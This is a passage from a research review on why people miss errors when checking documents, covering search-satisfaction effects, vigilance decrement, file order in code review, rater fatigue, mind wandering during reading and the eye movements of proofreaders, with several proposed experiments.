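Adamo, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff tried to remove this bias in 2019 by showing the same arrangement of letters three times, once with both targets and once with each target alone. This let them compare how often people found the second target with how often they found the same target in the same place on its own. The loss was still large, at 1.50 times its standard deviation across people, compared with 1.63 by the usual method. In percentages it was more moderate. When the two targets were equally visible, people found a lone target in 79% of the displays. If the targets had not affected each other, people would have found both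 in about 63% of the two-target displays (0.79 × 0.79), but they did so in 55%. With one dark and one pale target, they found both in 45%, compared with an expected 54%. These percentages don't take into account which target people found first, so they measure the overall effect of a second target rather than the effect of having already found one.

Becker and colleagues found that matching the arrangement does not make the comparison fair, because the same target in the same place can be easy to find on one occasion and hard on another. They calculated how often people should find the second target if the two finds were independent, and compared that with how often they did. With this method, the effect in the 2019 data fell to 0.95 standard deviations but remained significant. In two experiments of their own, with 59 students in all, the usual method showed a significant effect and the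 new one did not.

The same problem may affect some of the radiology results. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Berbaum's team in which the effect was significant only when the team limited the analysis to the 85% of cases in which radiologists had reported the added abnormality. More recent results are mixed. In *Great expectations*, two groups that received slightly different instructions found both targets about equally often (56% and 53%) but differed in their subsequent misses. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports no subsequent misses when people searched for categories of things. The effect probably exists, but it is smaller than the early figures suggest and does not appear in every task.

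### Why people miss the second target

If satisfaction with the first find caused the later misses, people would stop searching soon after it. But Berbaum and colleagues found that radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one, and people searching for letters rarely stopped straight after a find. Satisfaction may still contribute, because people who searched for less time after the first target missed the second more often, even after researchers allowed for how well they could sustain attention. People also searched longer when they expected another target.

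According to the *perceptual set* explanation, finding a target prepares people to see more of the same kind, which makes them more likely to miss a different kind. Biggs and colleagues tested this with simulated luggage and nearly 100 possible targets. People missed fewer second targets when the two had the same colour or came from the same category, such as a gun and bullets, and fewest when they were identical. But people still missed some identical second targets, so a perceptual set cannot be the only cause.

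The third explanation is that the found target uses up attention or working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets if the first one vanished from the display as soon as they found it, presumably because they no longer had to keep track of it. Attention also seems to lapse for a moment after a find. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* links some of the misses to the *attentional blink*, a drop in detection 200 to 500 milliseconds after a target. In line with the third explanation, Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which clutter made no difference to detecting a lone target but led people to miss a second one.

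In *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors*, Adamo and Schmidt propose combining the three explanations. In their account, the found target becomes a template, a mental picture of what to look for. While people hold the template in working memory, they notice similar items more readily and have less capacity for anything else. The template then fades, which would explain why people who search for longer miss less. Adamo and Schmidt describe three behavioural experiments and one recording of brain activity that test these predictions.

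Henderson, Birch-Hurst and Clark (2026) raise a different possibility in *From Detection to Disruption*, an eye-tracking study of 178 adults. They found that people surveyed the whole scene before finding the first target but did not survey it again when they looked for the second. They suggest that people develop a bias towards certain places while looking for the first target and keep it as they continue searching.

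### What would differ in running text

The studies that Adamo and colleagues review used X-rays, arrays of letters and simulated luggage, and none used running text. Cambridge Assessment's *What impacts success in proofreading* notes that experiments on proofreading are scarce. We can therefore only infer from other tasks whether finding one error makes a reader miss the next.

Ahr's experiment is the nearest evidence, and it is weak. Detection rose as errors became denser, up to 30 per five pages, and then dipped. If each find made the next error much harder to catch, detection should have fallen steadily. The dip fits Ahr's idea of a lapse after each find, but an attentional blink probably doesn't explain it. At 120 errors per five pages of 250 words each, there is about one error in every ten words, so someone reading 250 words a minute would meet the next error about two and a half seconds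 after the last, long after a blink has ended. A blink could affect only the next word or two, and stopping to mark the first error would give the reader time to recover.

Satisfaction, in its original sense of stopping the search, should have little effect on someone looking for misspellings, because they still have to read the rest of the page. It more plausibly affects someone who has to reach a verdict, such as a peer reviewer. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw in a paper's method has enough reason to reject the paper and may read the remaining pages less critically. Some of the reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' study may have stopped looking for this reason, but the number of errors they found is not enough to establish that they did.

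A perceptual set is the cause most likely to carry over to text, because errors in a document differ much more than Ts in a display do. Someone who has just corrected three misspellings is attending to letters and could easily pass over a patient total that doesn't match the one on an earlier page. How the reader marks errors might matter too. An X in the margin leaves the mistake in view, while correcting it on screen removes it, as Cain and Mitroff did with their targets. If a found error uses up working memory, readers who correct as they go should miss fewer of the errors that follow.

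An experiment on these questions would need two versions of a text, one with a pair of errors and one with only the later error of the pair. Readers would nearly always meet the earlier error first, which would remove most of the bias that Becker and colleagues identified. A fair comparison would include everyone who read either version, not only those who caught the earlier error, since those readers were probably more attentive at that point and so more likely to catch the later one too.

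Varying the distance between the two errors would help to separate the explanations. If the cause is an attentional blink, detection should recover within a few words. If it is a perceptual set, the losses should last longer and mainly affect errors of a different kind from the first. If readers are satisfied once they have found an error, their detection of every kind of error should stay lower until the end of the document.

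## Whether detection falls over a long reading or checking session

Proofreading is a common illustration of the vigilance decrement. Shalev begins a note on Mackworth's clock by remarking that spotting a misspelling in one sentence is easy and checking a long text is harder. A long text would be harder even for a reader whose attention stayed constant. A reader who catches 80% of errors has an 80% chance of finding the only error on a page, but only an 11% chance of finding all ten errors in a report. A vigilance decrement would mean that the 80% rate itself falls during the session.

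### Monitoring digits

Mackworth's observers watched for a movement that looked different from the rest. A proofreader has to judge what symbols mean, a kind of monitoring psychologists call *cognitive vigilance*. In 1984 Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits and asked them to report those that fit a rule. When the rule was simple (the digits differ by no more than 1), detection fell over time. When the rule was more complex (the digits must also add up to between 4 and 14), detection gradually rose, perhaps because people became more motivated and put in more effort.

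Loeb and colleagues failed to reproduce this rise in 1987, and the 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues suggested that it occurs only under very particular conditions. So it is weak evidence that people checking a difficult report improve as they go on. Other experiments with symbols have found anything from no change to a steep fall. In a 2019 study by Claypoole and colleagues, which also used pairs of digits, the hit rate dropped by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

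Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, suspect that the tasks explain some of this inconsistency. Anyone who can see the digits clearly knows whether they differ by 1, so mistakes are probably guesses or slips. Signal detection theory does not fit such mistakes, so its measure of sensitivity, d′, can fall when sensitivity has not. Other supposedly cognitive tasks were partly tests of eyesight. In one, people looked for lowercase letters among capitals, and the decrement was largest when other letters crowded the target.

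The team therefore designed a task in which the evidence was uncertain. Every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, participants saw a set of four three-digit numbers, which they were asked to imagine were readings of activity on a computer network. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, both with a standard deviation of 20. Malicious sets made up 20% of the total, and participants pressed a key if a set looked malicious. The researchers analysed data from 180 people and compared the first four minutes with the last four.

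In their model, a person on each trial either estimated the average of the numbers and compared it with a cutoff, or had lapsed and was guessing. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and the share of lapsed guesses that were "malicious" fell from 70% to 56%. But the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point, a change too small to distinguish from none.

One reason is that participants got better at estimating the average, perhaps because they learned to do it more accurately or began to take in more of the four numbers. This alone would have raised the hit rate by about one point, while the changes in lapses and guesses would have lowered it by about 1.4 points. The other reason is that lapses were rare and had little effect, since people who guessed "malicious" more than half the time still caught many of the targets.

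A proofreader whose mind is elsewhere marks nothing, so each lapse lowers detection more. Even so, for someone who catches 77% of errors while paying attention, the same rise in lapses would lower the overall detection rate only from about 73% to 72%.

Participants' criterion did not become stricter either, unlike in most experiments with sights and sounds. Gyles and colleagues point out that people could remember a cutoff such as 500. Spelling also has a fixed standard, but judging whether a claim is adequately supported does not, so a drifting criterion is probably a bigger risk for people who check meaning.

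The result may not hold for longer sessions or rarer targets. Targets made up at most 10% of the trials in Warm's experiments and 2% in Claypoole's, and both teams saw much larger falls in detection in some conditions. Errors in an edited report are rarer still, so this comparison suggests that detection should fall sharply. However, readers set their own pace and can reread, which might reduce the fall.

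### Hours of proofreading

The longest proofreading sessions on record took up most of a working day. In 1984, Gould and Grischkowsky had 24 clerk-typists proofread articles in six hour-long periods, each with 45 minutes of reading. The articles contained about one misspelling per 150 words, and there were more pages than anyone could finish. According to approximate values from the published graphs, given in the Cambridge Assessment review, readers missed about 30% of the errors on paper in all six periods. On a screen, they missed between about 30% and 35%, with no steady trend.

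The typists did read faster as the day went on. On paper, their speed rose from about 0.8 pages a minute in the first two periods to about 1.0 in the other four, and on the screen it rose slightly. They were therefore finding more errors per minute at the end of the day than at the beginning. Practice may have made them more efficient, or it may have hidden some fatigue, as better estimation hid lapses in the digit task. If they had kept to their original pace, they might have found either more or fewer errors in the afternoon than in the morning.

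The hourly averages could also hide a decrement within each period. If the typists had breaks between texts and recovered during them, detection could have fallen by the same amount in each 45-minute period, and the six averages would still be equal.

An experiment by Wilkinson and Robinshaw in 1987 comes closer to testing this, because it divided 50 minutes of continuous proofreading into ten-minute periods. The 24 readers were between 22 and 65 years old, and five had some experience of proofreading. They called out misspellings, wrong capitals, and missing or extra spaces in a text about the countryside. The approximate results were:

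| Minutes | Missed on paper | Lines read on paper | Missed on screen | Lines read on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 22% | 145 | 25% | 110 |
| 11–20 | 25% | 150 | 33% | 115 |
| 21–30 | 25% | 150 | 30% | 115 |
| 31–40 | 22% | 150 | 30% | 115 |
| 41–50 | 25% | 150 | 38% | 125 |

On paper, detection hardly fell. Misses rose by three points, but the text had about two errors in every 16 lines, so a reader met about 19 in ten minutes and the rise amounts to little more than half an error. On the screen, a 1980s model with light green letters on darker green, misses rose by 13 points, and the difference between the two trends was statistically significant. The rise on screen was uneven, with part of it in the second ten minutes and part in the last ten, when readers also sped up from 115 lines to 125. Those readers may have been tired or hurrying to finish.

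Shorter experiments show no decline. In 1983 Wright and Lickorish gave 16 people two texts of about 1,500 words each, with 39 errors per text and no time limit. People read the second text faster in all four comparisons that the review reports; one average on paper fell from 11.0 minutes to 9.9. They also missed slightly fewer errors in the second text, but the difference was not significant. Köpper, Mayr and Buchner (2016) had one group proofread seven texts for three minutes each, and another group proofread 21. Both groups scored about 12 errors per text after the researchers subtracted false alarms, although the second group's session was three times as long. The comparison is loose because the groups were in separate experiments, but a steep decline would have lowered the second group's average.

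Ahr's readers also did about as well on the second five pages as on the first, averaging 79% on each across the six groups. These studies suggest that people looking for misspellings on paper lose at most a few percentage points in the first hour, much less than the ten-point fall Teichner calculated for visual monitoring.

The evidence is narrow, however. Apart from Köpper's experiments, the studies are about 40 years old or older. Most of the errors were misspellings, and the long sessions had at least one planted error per 150 words. None of these studies had readers spend hours looking for false or contradictory statements that appeared once every few thousand words.

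### The last file in a code review

Code review is closer to checking reports, because reviewers look for errors of meaning. Developers read a colleague's changes before adding them to a program, and the usual tools list the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied 219,476 sets of changes from 138 projects and found that files lower in the list received fewer comments. The pattern remained after they allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests, since test files tend to come late in alphabetical order.

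Fewer comments do not necessarily mean more missed defects, so the team also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review five short files, without mentioning that two contained a planted defect. In one, the code gave no discount to customers at membership level 2, although the description above it specified 10%. In the other, a missing instruction made the program add a second charge to some shipping costs. Half of the reviewers saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw the reverse.

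Reviewers found the discount defect in 34 of 56 cases (61%) when its file came first and in 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The team reports this as 64% lower odds, while the share of reviewers who found the defect fell by about two fifths. The shipping defect showed a smaller difference, 52% against 43%, which was not significant. Both differences point the same way, so the experiment does not establish whether position matters more for one defect than for the other. Finding one defect had no detectable effect on finding the other, so a subsequent search miss is an unlikely explanation.

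Fatigue is also an unlikely cause, because the five files had only 44 to 63 lines each. A simpler explanation is that reviewers spent less time on the last file, which was visible on their screens for an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first. Most reviewers were unaware that a file's position had an effect. When asked, 73% said it had not influenced whether they found the discount defect, and 76% said the same of the shipping defect.

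Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) found only a slight sign of this effect in *Does Order Matter?*, a much larger study of 330,343 sets of changes to real projects on the website GitHub. They counted a file as defective if the next set of changes to it included a bug fix, identified by words such as "fix" or "crash" in developers' notes. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position were defective, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. These rates are so high that the count probably includes a good deal of routine maintenance.

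The standardised difference in position between defective and clean files was close to zero, at 0.044. Even that difference may not come from reviewers' attention, because alphabetical order puts different kinds of files at different places in the list, and only very large sets of changes have files as far down as thirtieth. Position in the list also does not always match reading order. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from the alphabetical sequence.

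The clearer result is that each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. Reviewers of a long document may therefore check all of it less closely, including the first page, and comparing early and late pages would not show this.

### Scorers and judges

People who score essays or recorded speech for language tests work through long queues, as proofreaders do, but they usually have no definite error to find. Fatigue would show up as scores that become less consistent or drift up or down. Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, name sequencing and timing alongside fatigue as influences on test scores. A scorer may mark an essay harshly because the one before it was excellent, whether or not the scorer is tired.

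Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, noted that researchers knew little about fatigue and scoring quality. They assigned 72 raters to four kinds of shift and had them score about 14,000 recorded answers from the TOEFL, a test of English. The shifts differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters worked on a task without stopping. If raters recover after a rest, as Mackworth's observers did, six hours with regular breaks could harm scoring less than two hours without any.

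The most recent comparison of early and late judgements found almost no change. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 251 judges read pairs of short opinion pieces and pick the one written by a human. All the writers had access to the same AI chatbot, but one writer in each pair was warned that a detection tool would check the result. Judges picked the unwarned writer's piece as the human one 45.9% of the time in the first third of their sessions, 45.7% in the middle third and 46.0% in the last.

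This is a weak test of fatigue. The judges made 1,999 choices, about eight each, so the "late" pairs came after only five or six others. They saw previews of 150 words and in 76% of cases never opened the full text. They had to wait ten seconds before choosing, and a quarter of the choices came within 10.6 seconds. Judges could also stop at any time, and most did not finish, so bored judges may have left before their choices became careless.

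Accuracy also had very little room to fall, because neither answer was really correct and the preference was only four points from chance. If every judge had started guessing in the last third, the rate would have moved from 46% to 50%. With about 670 choices in each third, chance alone often produces a difference of two or three points.

### Time, place and speed

Readers may miss more errors near the end of a document because they have been working too long, because the later pages are harder, with more tables or technical detail, or because they read those pages faster. On the other hand, after 50 pages they know the author's vocabulary and habits, which makes errors easier to spot. In most of the studies, at least two of these factors changed together. The code review experiment controlled for file difficulty by swapping the files, but reviewers still spent less time on the last one.

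An experiment could separate the causes with a 20,000-word report in two halves, each taking about an hour to read and containing 20 planted errors that a reader can detect without the other half. Four groups of readers would check it:

| Group | Task beforehand | Order of the halves | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | First, second | Free |
| B | An hour of proofreading another text | First, second | Free |
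| C | None | Second, first | Free |
| D | None | First, second | Fixed |

Groups A and B read the same opening pages with the same knowledge of the report, so a difference between their results there would be an effect of time on task. Group A starts fresh on the first half and group C starts fresh on the second, so a difference in that first hour would mean that one half is harder. Group A then reads the second half after an hour of reading. If group A did much worse than group C on the second half, but group B did no worse than group A on the opening pages, the cause would probably be having read the first half, which might, for example, have given readers a false sense of knowing the material.

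Group D would show whether speed matters. The program would display every page for the same time, the average that readers like those in group A spend on the opening pages. If detection fell in group A but held steady in group D, group A's decline would probably be due to readers speeding up. Recording reading times and adjusting for them afterwards would be less reliable, because readers slow down to mark the errors they find. The pages with the most detections therefore also tend to take the longest.

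Such an experiment would need about 125 readers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between them, assuming that readers' underlying detection rates have a standard deviation of about ten points. About 30 per group would be enough to detect a ten-point difference. The researchers would also have to count false marks, in case tired readers missed more errors only because they had become more reluctant to mark them.

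## Mind wandering while reading

People lapsed on only 5% to 7% of trials in Gyles and colleagues' digit task. Readers of continuous text report mind wandering far more often. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of 20% to 40% of reading time.

*Mind wandering* means thinking about something unrelated to the task. In a reader it produces *mindless reading*, in which the eyes keep moving along the lines but the reader takes in little or none of the meaning. This is not the same as tiredness, since it also happens to rested readers and a tired reader can still follow every sentence. It also differs from skimming, in which the reader chooses to skip parts of the text to save time.

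Fabry and Kukkonen (2019), in *Reconsidering the Mind-Wandering Reader*, distinguish *tuning out*, when readers can notice that their thoughts have drifted, from *zoning out*, when they don't notice until the episode is over. Someone who tunes out while checking a report can go back over the paragraph, but someone who zones out may not know which paragraphs to reread.

Some mind wandering is useful. In *Mind wandering may both promote and impair learning*, Soemer, Gericke and Schiefele (2023) counted thoughts about the text separately from unrelated ones. For example, a proofreader who pauses to wonder whether a number is plausible is still checking the text.

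### Asking people where their minds were

Researchers mostly measure mind wandering by asking people about it. Schooler, Reichle and Halpern used two methods together in 2004. In the *self-caught* method, readers press a key whenever they notice their mind has wandered. In the *probe-caught* method, a prompt interrupts them at unpredictable moments to ask whether they were paying attention to the text. Such studies typically find that people notice only a small proportion of their episodes, according to *Motivating meta-awareness of mind wandering* (Zedelius, Broadway and Schooler, 2015).

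Self-caught reports depend on how often people notice their minds wandering as well as on how often it happens. In a 2009 experiment by Sayette and colleagues, people who had drunk alcohol caught themselves mind wandering less often, but reported it more often when prompted.

Probes avoid that problem but have others. People are more likely to report mind wandering when the probes are further apart, as Seli, Carriere and colleagues (2013) found in *How few and far between*. One reason may be that each probe brings attention back to the task. In the visual task of *Temporal kinetics of brain state effects on visual perception*, reports of being off task fell immediately after a probe and began to rise again within seconds. Frequent probes may therefore make mind wandering look rarer than it is in uninterrupted reading. The answers are also hard to interpret, because some people remember an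 unrelated thought while others only feel that they weren't attending. *How Do You Know If You Were Mind Wandering* distinguishes these two experiences.

Zedelius and colleagues tried to make self-reports of mind wandering more truthful. They falsely told some students that a camera could detect mind wandering from their eyes. They also offered some of these students money for accurate reports, and others money for both accuracy and often catching their minds wandering. Students paid to catch themselves did so more often, but their minds did not wander more overall. Self-reports also agreed better with how much nonsense students failed to notice in the story, an independent sign of inattention.

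### How often minds wander

Rates of mind wandering vary widely between studies. In *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes*, people who read a story without interference reported mind wandering at 16% of the probes, and people who read it with visual noise at 22%. Four students who read a whole novel in a laboratory (described below) were off task at only 9% of the prompts.

Mind wandering tends to become more frequent with time on task, according to *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), a meta-analysis of individual participant data. It rose more slowly in reading than in the Sustained Attention to Response Task. Among seven groups of readers who answered probes about whether they were on or off task, it rose in six, by very different amounts. In one of these groups, a typical reader's chance of being off task went from about 25% at the start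 to 37% after 20 minutes. In the seventh group, it fell from 23% to 21%. In *Mind wandering during attention performance*, people with many symptoms of inattention reported more mind wandering than others in the first half of a reading task, but the others had caught up by the second half.

Text difficulty has a less consistent effect. *The relationship between mind wandering and reading comprehension* (2022), a meta-analysis by Bonifacci, Viroli and colleagues, includes four correlations between difficulty and mind wandering, all positive but ranging from 0.03 to 0.26. Around 1990, Giambra and Grodsky found that mind wandering depended on readers' interest and not on difficulty, although their easy and difficult passages also differed in subject. Section length may matter as well. Forrin and colleagues found more mind wandering when a text was divided into long sections than into short ones,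 and suggested this was because long sections look more demanding.

### What the eyes do

A reader's eyes move in jumps, separated by pauses called *fixations*. Attentive readers look longer at rare words than at common ones. This *word-frequency effect* suggests that the time they spend on a word depends partly on how long they take to recognise it. If the effect weakens, their eyes are probably moving on whether or not they have recognised the word.

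Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010), in *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading*, studied mind wandering in four students, who each read all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* in 12 to 15 one-hour sessions. The team chose a few readers and many hours because pilot work had suggested that people's minds wander less while an eye tracker is new to them. The students pressed a key when they noticed themselves "zoning out", and a prompt asked every two to four minutes whether they were doing so. They noticed it themselves 90 times and reported it another 53 times when prompted.

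The researchers then examined the eye movements in periods of between 2.5 seconds and two minutes before each report. They compared these with the same periods before prompts at which the student had been attending. Three differences emerged:

- Fixations were longer before self-caught episodes, in every period of ten seconds or more. Before probe-caught episodes, the difference was less consistent.
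- The word-frequency effect was not detectable in the last ten seconds before students caught themselves, or in the last five seconds before a prompt caught them.
- In the last 2.5 seconds before students caught themselves, they looked at fewer words, went back less often and looked away from the text more. They may partly have been looking for the key.

The word-frequency result is weaker than it first appears. In the 30 seconds before a report, the estimated effect of word frequency on how long readers looked at a word was at least as large in mindless reading as in attentive reading. The analysis of attentive reading also had at least seven times as much data, so an effect of the same size was more likely to be statistically significant in that analysis.

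Later studies have supported some of these signs better than others. Mézière and colleagues combined 16 datasets and compared 11 measures of eye movements, of which only two differed reliably. Mind-wandering readers skipped more words, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and made fewer fixations on each word, by 0.9 standard deviations, although results for the second measure varied widely across the four datasets that included it. Their fixations were longer on average, by 0.41 standard deviations, but this difference was compatible with zero. There was no sign that these readers finished sooner, as skimmers would.

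The researchers could not pool the word-frequency effect because too few studies had reported it in a comparable form. The effect weakened in their own data from 56 Finnish readers: word length and frequency had less influence on which words they skipped when they were off task. Franklin, Schooler and Smallwood (2011) also found that readers who saw one word at a time responded less to the words' properties when their minds wandered.

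The Finnish readers were also less likely to go back to a long word they had skipped. This matters for proofreading because a reader is unlikely to notice a misspelling in the middle of a long word they never looked at.

### Unnoticed nonsense

The experiments most relevant to missed errors test whether readers notice when a text stops making sense. Smallwood, Fishman and Schooler (2007), in *Counting the cost of an absent mind*, used sentences whose nouns had been swapped, leaving them grammatical but meaningless. Researchers call such text *gibberish*.

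In the experiment by Zedelius and colleagues, university students read a story written for seven-year-olds, one word at a time, and pressed a key when they noticed it had turned into gibberish. In one sentence, the boys "needed box to go to the money" instead of needing money to go to the circus. There were 28 such passages, and each continued for up to five sentences if the student didn't react. University students could easily follow the story, so one who read five sentences of gibberish without reacting had probably stopped paying attention. Unlike someone checking a document, however, the students could not look back.

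Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert (2012), in *Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply*, used errors more like those in a real document. Thirty German students aged 17 to 20 read 50 short stories, 17,500 words in all, and reported whenever the text became meaningless. The errors were invented words, words in the wrong position, statements that contradicted common knowledge or an adjacent sentence, and gibberish sentences. The researchers told the students to respond even when unsure, which should have kept their criterion liberal, and included sentences without errors to calculate sensitivity.

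The students were less likely to notice errors they could detect only by understanding the meaning than errors they could detect from a single word. To explain this, Schad and colleagues proposed that inattention has levels. In *deep* inattention, the reader does not process the words. In *weak* inattention, the reader still recognises words but does not connect them into sentences or a story.

The eye movements fit this proposal. Before students missed an error, the time they spent looking at each word depended less on the word itself. About five seconds before an invented word appeared, the length of single fixations predicted whether a student would miss it. The error could not have caused that change, so the inattention came first.

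The weak point of the design is that Schad and colleagues defined mindless reading as overlooking an error. They used easy stories and invented words unlike any real word, so that attentive readers would have little reason to miss the errors. But attentive readers also miss contradictions, as a later section describes, so missing many of them is not enough to show that a student's mind was wandering. The evidence for weak inattention therefore depends mostly on the eye movements.

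If weak inattention exists, it is a particular problem for people who check documents. Someone in that state could keep correcting misspellings while missing a false claim, and would take each correction as a sign that they were paying attention.

### Cause and effect

People whose minds wander more while reading tend to understand less of the text. In their meta-analysis of 73 correlations from 25 articles, Bonifacci and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.21 between mind wandering and comprehension, or −0.23 in studies that used probes. Mind wandering accounts for only about 5% of the differences in comprehension between readers. Questionnaires about mind wandering in daily life had almost no correlation with comprehension, so it seems to be mind wandering during the reading itself that matters.

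The *cascade model*, which Smallwood proposed in 2011, assumes that mind wandering causes poorer comprehension. In this model, when attention turns inward, readers process the words less thoroughly, which weakens their understanding of each sentence and then of the whole text. But a correlation across readers does not show that mind wandering is the cause. Someone who can't follow an argument also has less to hold their attention, so poor comprehension could lead to mind wandering.

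Mind wandering and poor comprehension could also share a cause. Visual noise increased mind wandering among readers of the Sherlock Holmes story and lowered their score on factual questions from 10.0 to 8.7 out of 12. The noise could have lowered the score directly rather than through mind wandering. Bonifacci and colleagues compare mind wandering and comprehension to the two ends of a see-saw that working memory, interest and text length can tip either way.

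The experiments with nonsense suggest that inattention causes readers to miss errors, because the texts were easy and the inattention came first. In difficult documents, it is more plausible that poor comprehension causes the inattention. A checker who cannot follow a statistical section may start thinking about something else halfway through and miss the errors in it, but they would probably have missed many of them anyway.

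To test whether mind wandering causes checkers to miss errors, an experiment would have to change how much their minds wander without changing the text. Researchers could ask checkers to let their minds wander on some randomly chosen pages. People can readily do this deliberately, according to *Mind wandering on command*. But deliberate wandering might not have the same effects as spontaneous wandering, and only the spontaneous kind became more common in that study as the gap between probes grew.

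### Looking for errors, and interruptions

Most of these rates come from people who were reading to understand. Schad and colleagues accepted that looking for errors may make people read more attentively, and proofreading experiments give some idea of whether it does. The readers in Wilkinson and Robinshaw's study missed 22% to 25% of the errors when reading on paper. If they had read mindlessly 30% of the time and caught nothing during those periods, they would have missed at least 30%. So either their minds wandered less than 30% of the time, or they caught some misspellings while their minds were wandering, as weak inattention would allow.

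The same data are evidence against a steep rise in mind wandering. If a proofreader catches 80% of errors while attending and none otherwise, a rise in mind wandering from 25% to 37% of the time, as in the group described earlier, would lower the detection rate from 60% to about 50%. The detection rate of Wilkinson and Robinshaw's readers fell much less than this on paper. On screen, where misses rose more, mind wandering remains a possible cause.

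Interest and motivation seem to reduce mind wandering. Unsworth and McMillan found less of it among readers who were interested in the topic and among those who wanted to do well. Making a text harder to read is not a useful remedy. In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, hard-to-read type lowered people's motivation but did not change their mind wandering or comprehension.

Interruptions may help for a short time. Schooler, Reichle and Halpern suggested that breaks in a text, and perhaps even bold type, might prompt readers to notice that their minds have wandered. People report being off task less often after a probe, much as Mackworth's observers recovered after the telephone call. But in the visual task, attention began to drift again within seconds, so a question at the end of each chapter would probably do little to keep readers attentive during the pages in between.

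Varao Sousa and colleagues found that people's minds wandered most when they listened to a text, less when they read it silently and least when they read it aloud. A proofreader might therefore read aloud the pages where a missed error would matter most, although the experiment measured mind wandering and memory for the text, not error detection.

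## Spelling errors and wrong words: what proofreaders' eyes do

People also miss errors while paying attention. Many of these misses come from habits that make reading fast, and eye-tracking experiments show how much readers change those habits when they proofread.

### How skilled reading hides errors

Skilled readers look directly at most words, and when a word does not fit, they tend to slow down or go back almost at once. In 1967 Kenneth Goodman described reading as a guessing game, in which people take a few cues from the page and guess the rest. That would explain why readers miss misprints, but *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reports that decades of eye tracking have mostly refuted the idea.

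Proficient readers of English save time by skipping about a third of words, mostly short ones. *One page of text* (Strukelj and Niehorster, 2018) gives background figures of about 76% for the chance of skipping words of one or two letters, 42% for four letters and 5% for nine or ten. Readers usually begin to process a word before they skip it, while still looking at the previous word. They skip an expected word only if the letters they can see ahead match it, but they see those letters less sharply than the ones they look at directly.

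Readers spend less time on common words, as described earlier, and on words that the context leads them to expect, and they miss more errors in both. In a 1991 experiment by Van Orden, people were better at noticing "sleat" for "sleet" than "grean" for "green", which is a more common word. Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, tested expected words using a 14-page text about the politician Al Gore with 40 misspellings. Each misspelling had one wrong vowel that left the pronunciation unchanged, such as "systim". Some readers saw "systim" after "solar", where they would expect "system", and others saw it after "cosmos".

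Readers caught about 80% of the misspellings in expected words and 86% of those in unexpected words. Nearly all of the difference came from expected words with the wrong vowel in an unstressed syllable, which readers caught 77% of the time. In the other three combinations, they caught between 84% and 86%. Harris and Perfetti ran the experiment three times with different instructions, and each time readers did worse on expected words. In two of the three, however, the difference was not significant when tested across words rather than across readers, so a few words may account for part of it.

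### Looking for one kind of error

In 2010 Kaakinen and Hyönä asked Finnish speakers to read sentences for their meaning and then to check further sentences for misspellings that produced nonwords. They analysed only sentences without errors, so any difference between the tasks came from how people read, not from their reaction to mistakes. In ordinary reading, people looked at rare long words for 81 milliseconds longer than at common long words. In proofreading, this difference grew to 141 milliseconds. For short words, it grew from 30 to 79 milliseconds.

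Proofreaders may read more cautiously overall, in which case everything that affects how long they spend on a word, including its predictability, should have a larger effect than in ordinary reading. Or they may change only the processing that helps them find the errors they expect. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) tested these possibilities in two experiments, reported in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*. In each, 48 people read single sentences for comprehension and then proofread others, a third of which contained an error. One group looked for nonwords, such as "trcak" for "track", and the other looked for wrong words, such as "trial" for "trail".

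The researchers again analysed sentences without errors. Some had either a common or a rare word in the same position ("a black metal" or "a black alloy"), and others had an expected or an unexpected word ("pull up the weeds" or "pull up the roses"). The table gives the extra time, in milliseconds, that people spent on the rare or unexpected word:

| Comparison | Nonword group, reading | Nonword group, proofreading | Wrong-word group, reading | Wrong-word group, proofreading |
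|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, first visit | 14 | 45 | 12 | 37 |
| Rare word, all visits | 16 | 51 | 8 | 63 |
| Unexpected word, first visit | 12 | 16 | 14 | 27 |
| Unexpected word, all visits | 22 | 17 | 21 | 75 |

The effect of rarity grew in both groups. The effect of predictability grew significantly only in the wrong-word group, and only when the count included later visits to the word. This suggests that readers adjust to the error they expect. Readers can tell that "trcak" is misspelled without the rest of the sentence, but "trial" is wrong only in context. People probably waited for the rest of the sentence before deciding, because "on the trial" could still continue with "course". They also had a reason to avoid false alarms, since "INCORRECT!" appeared for three seconds after every wrong answer.

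Everyone read for comprehension first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the changes, but not the difference between the two groups. The researchers estimated that the predictability effect grew by 58 milliseconds in the wrong-word group and by close to zero in the nonword group, a gap of more than two standard errors.

Looking for wrong words was slower and less successful than looking for nonwords. The nonword group slowed from 327 words a minute in ordinary reading to 299 in proofreading, and found 89% of the errors. The wrong-word group slowed from 304 to 226 and found 81%. At these speeds, a 10,000-word report would take about 33 minutes to check for nonwords and 44 minutes to check for wrong words. People looking for nonwords spent no longer than usual on common words, while people looking for wrong words spent longer on all kinds of words.

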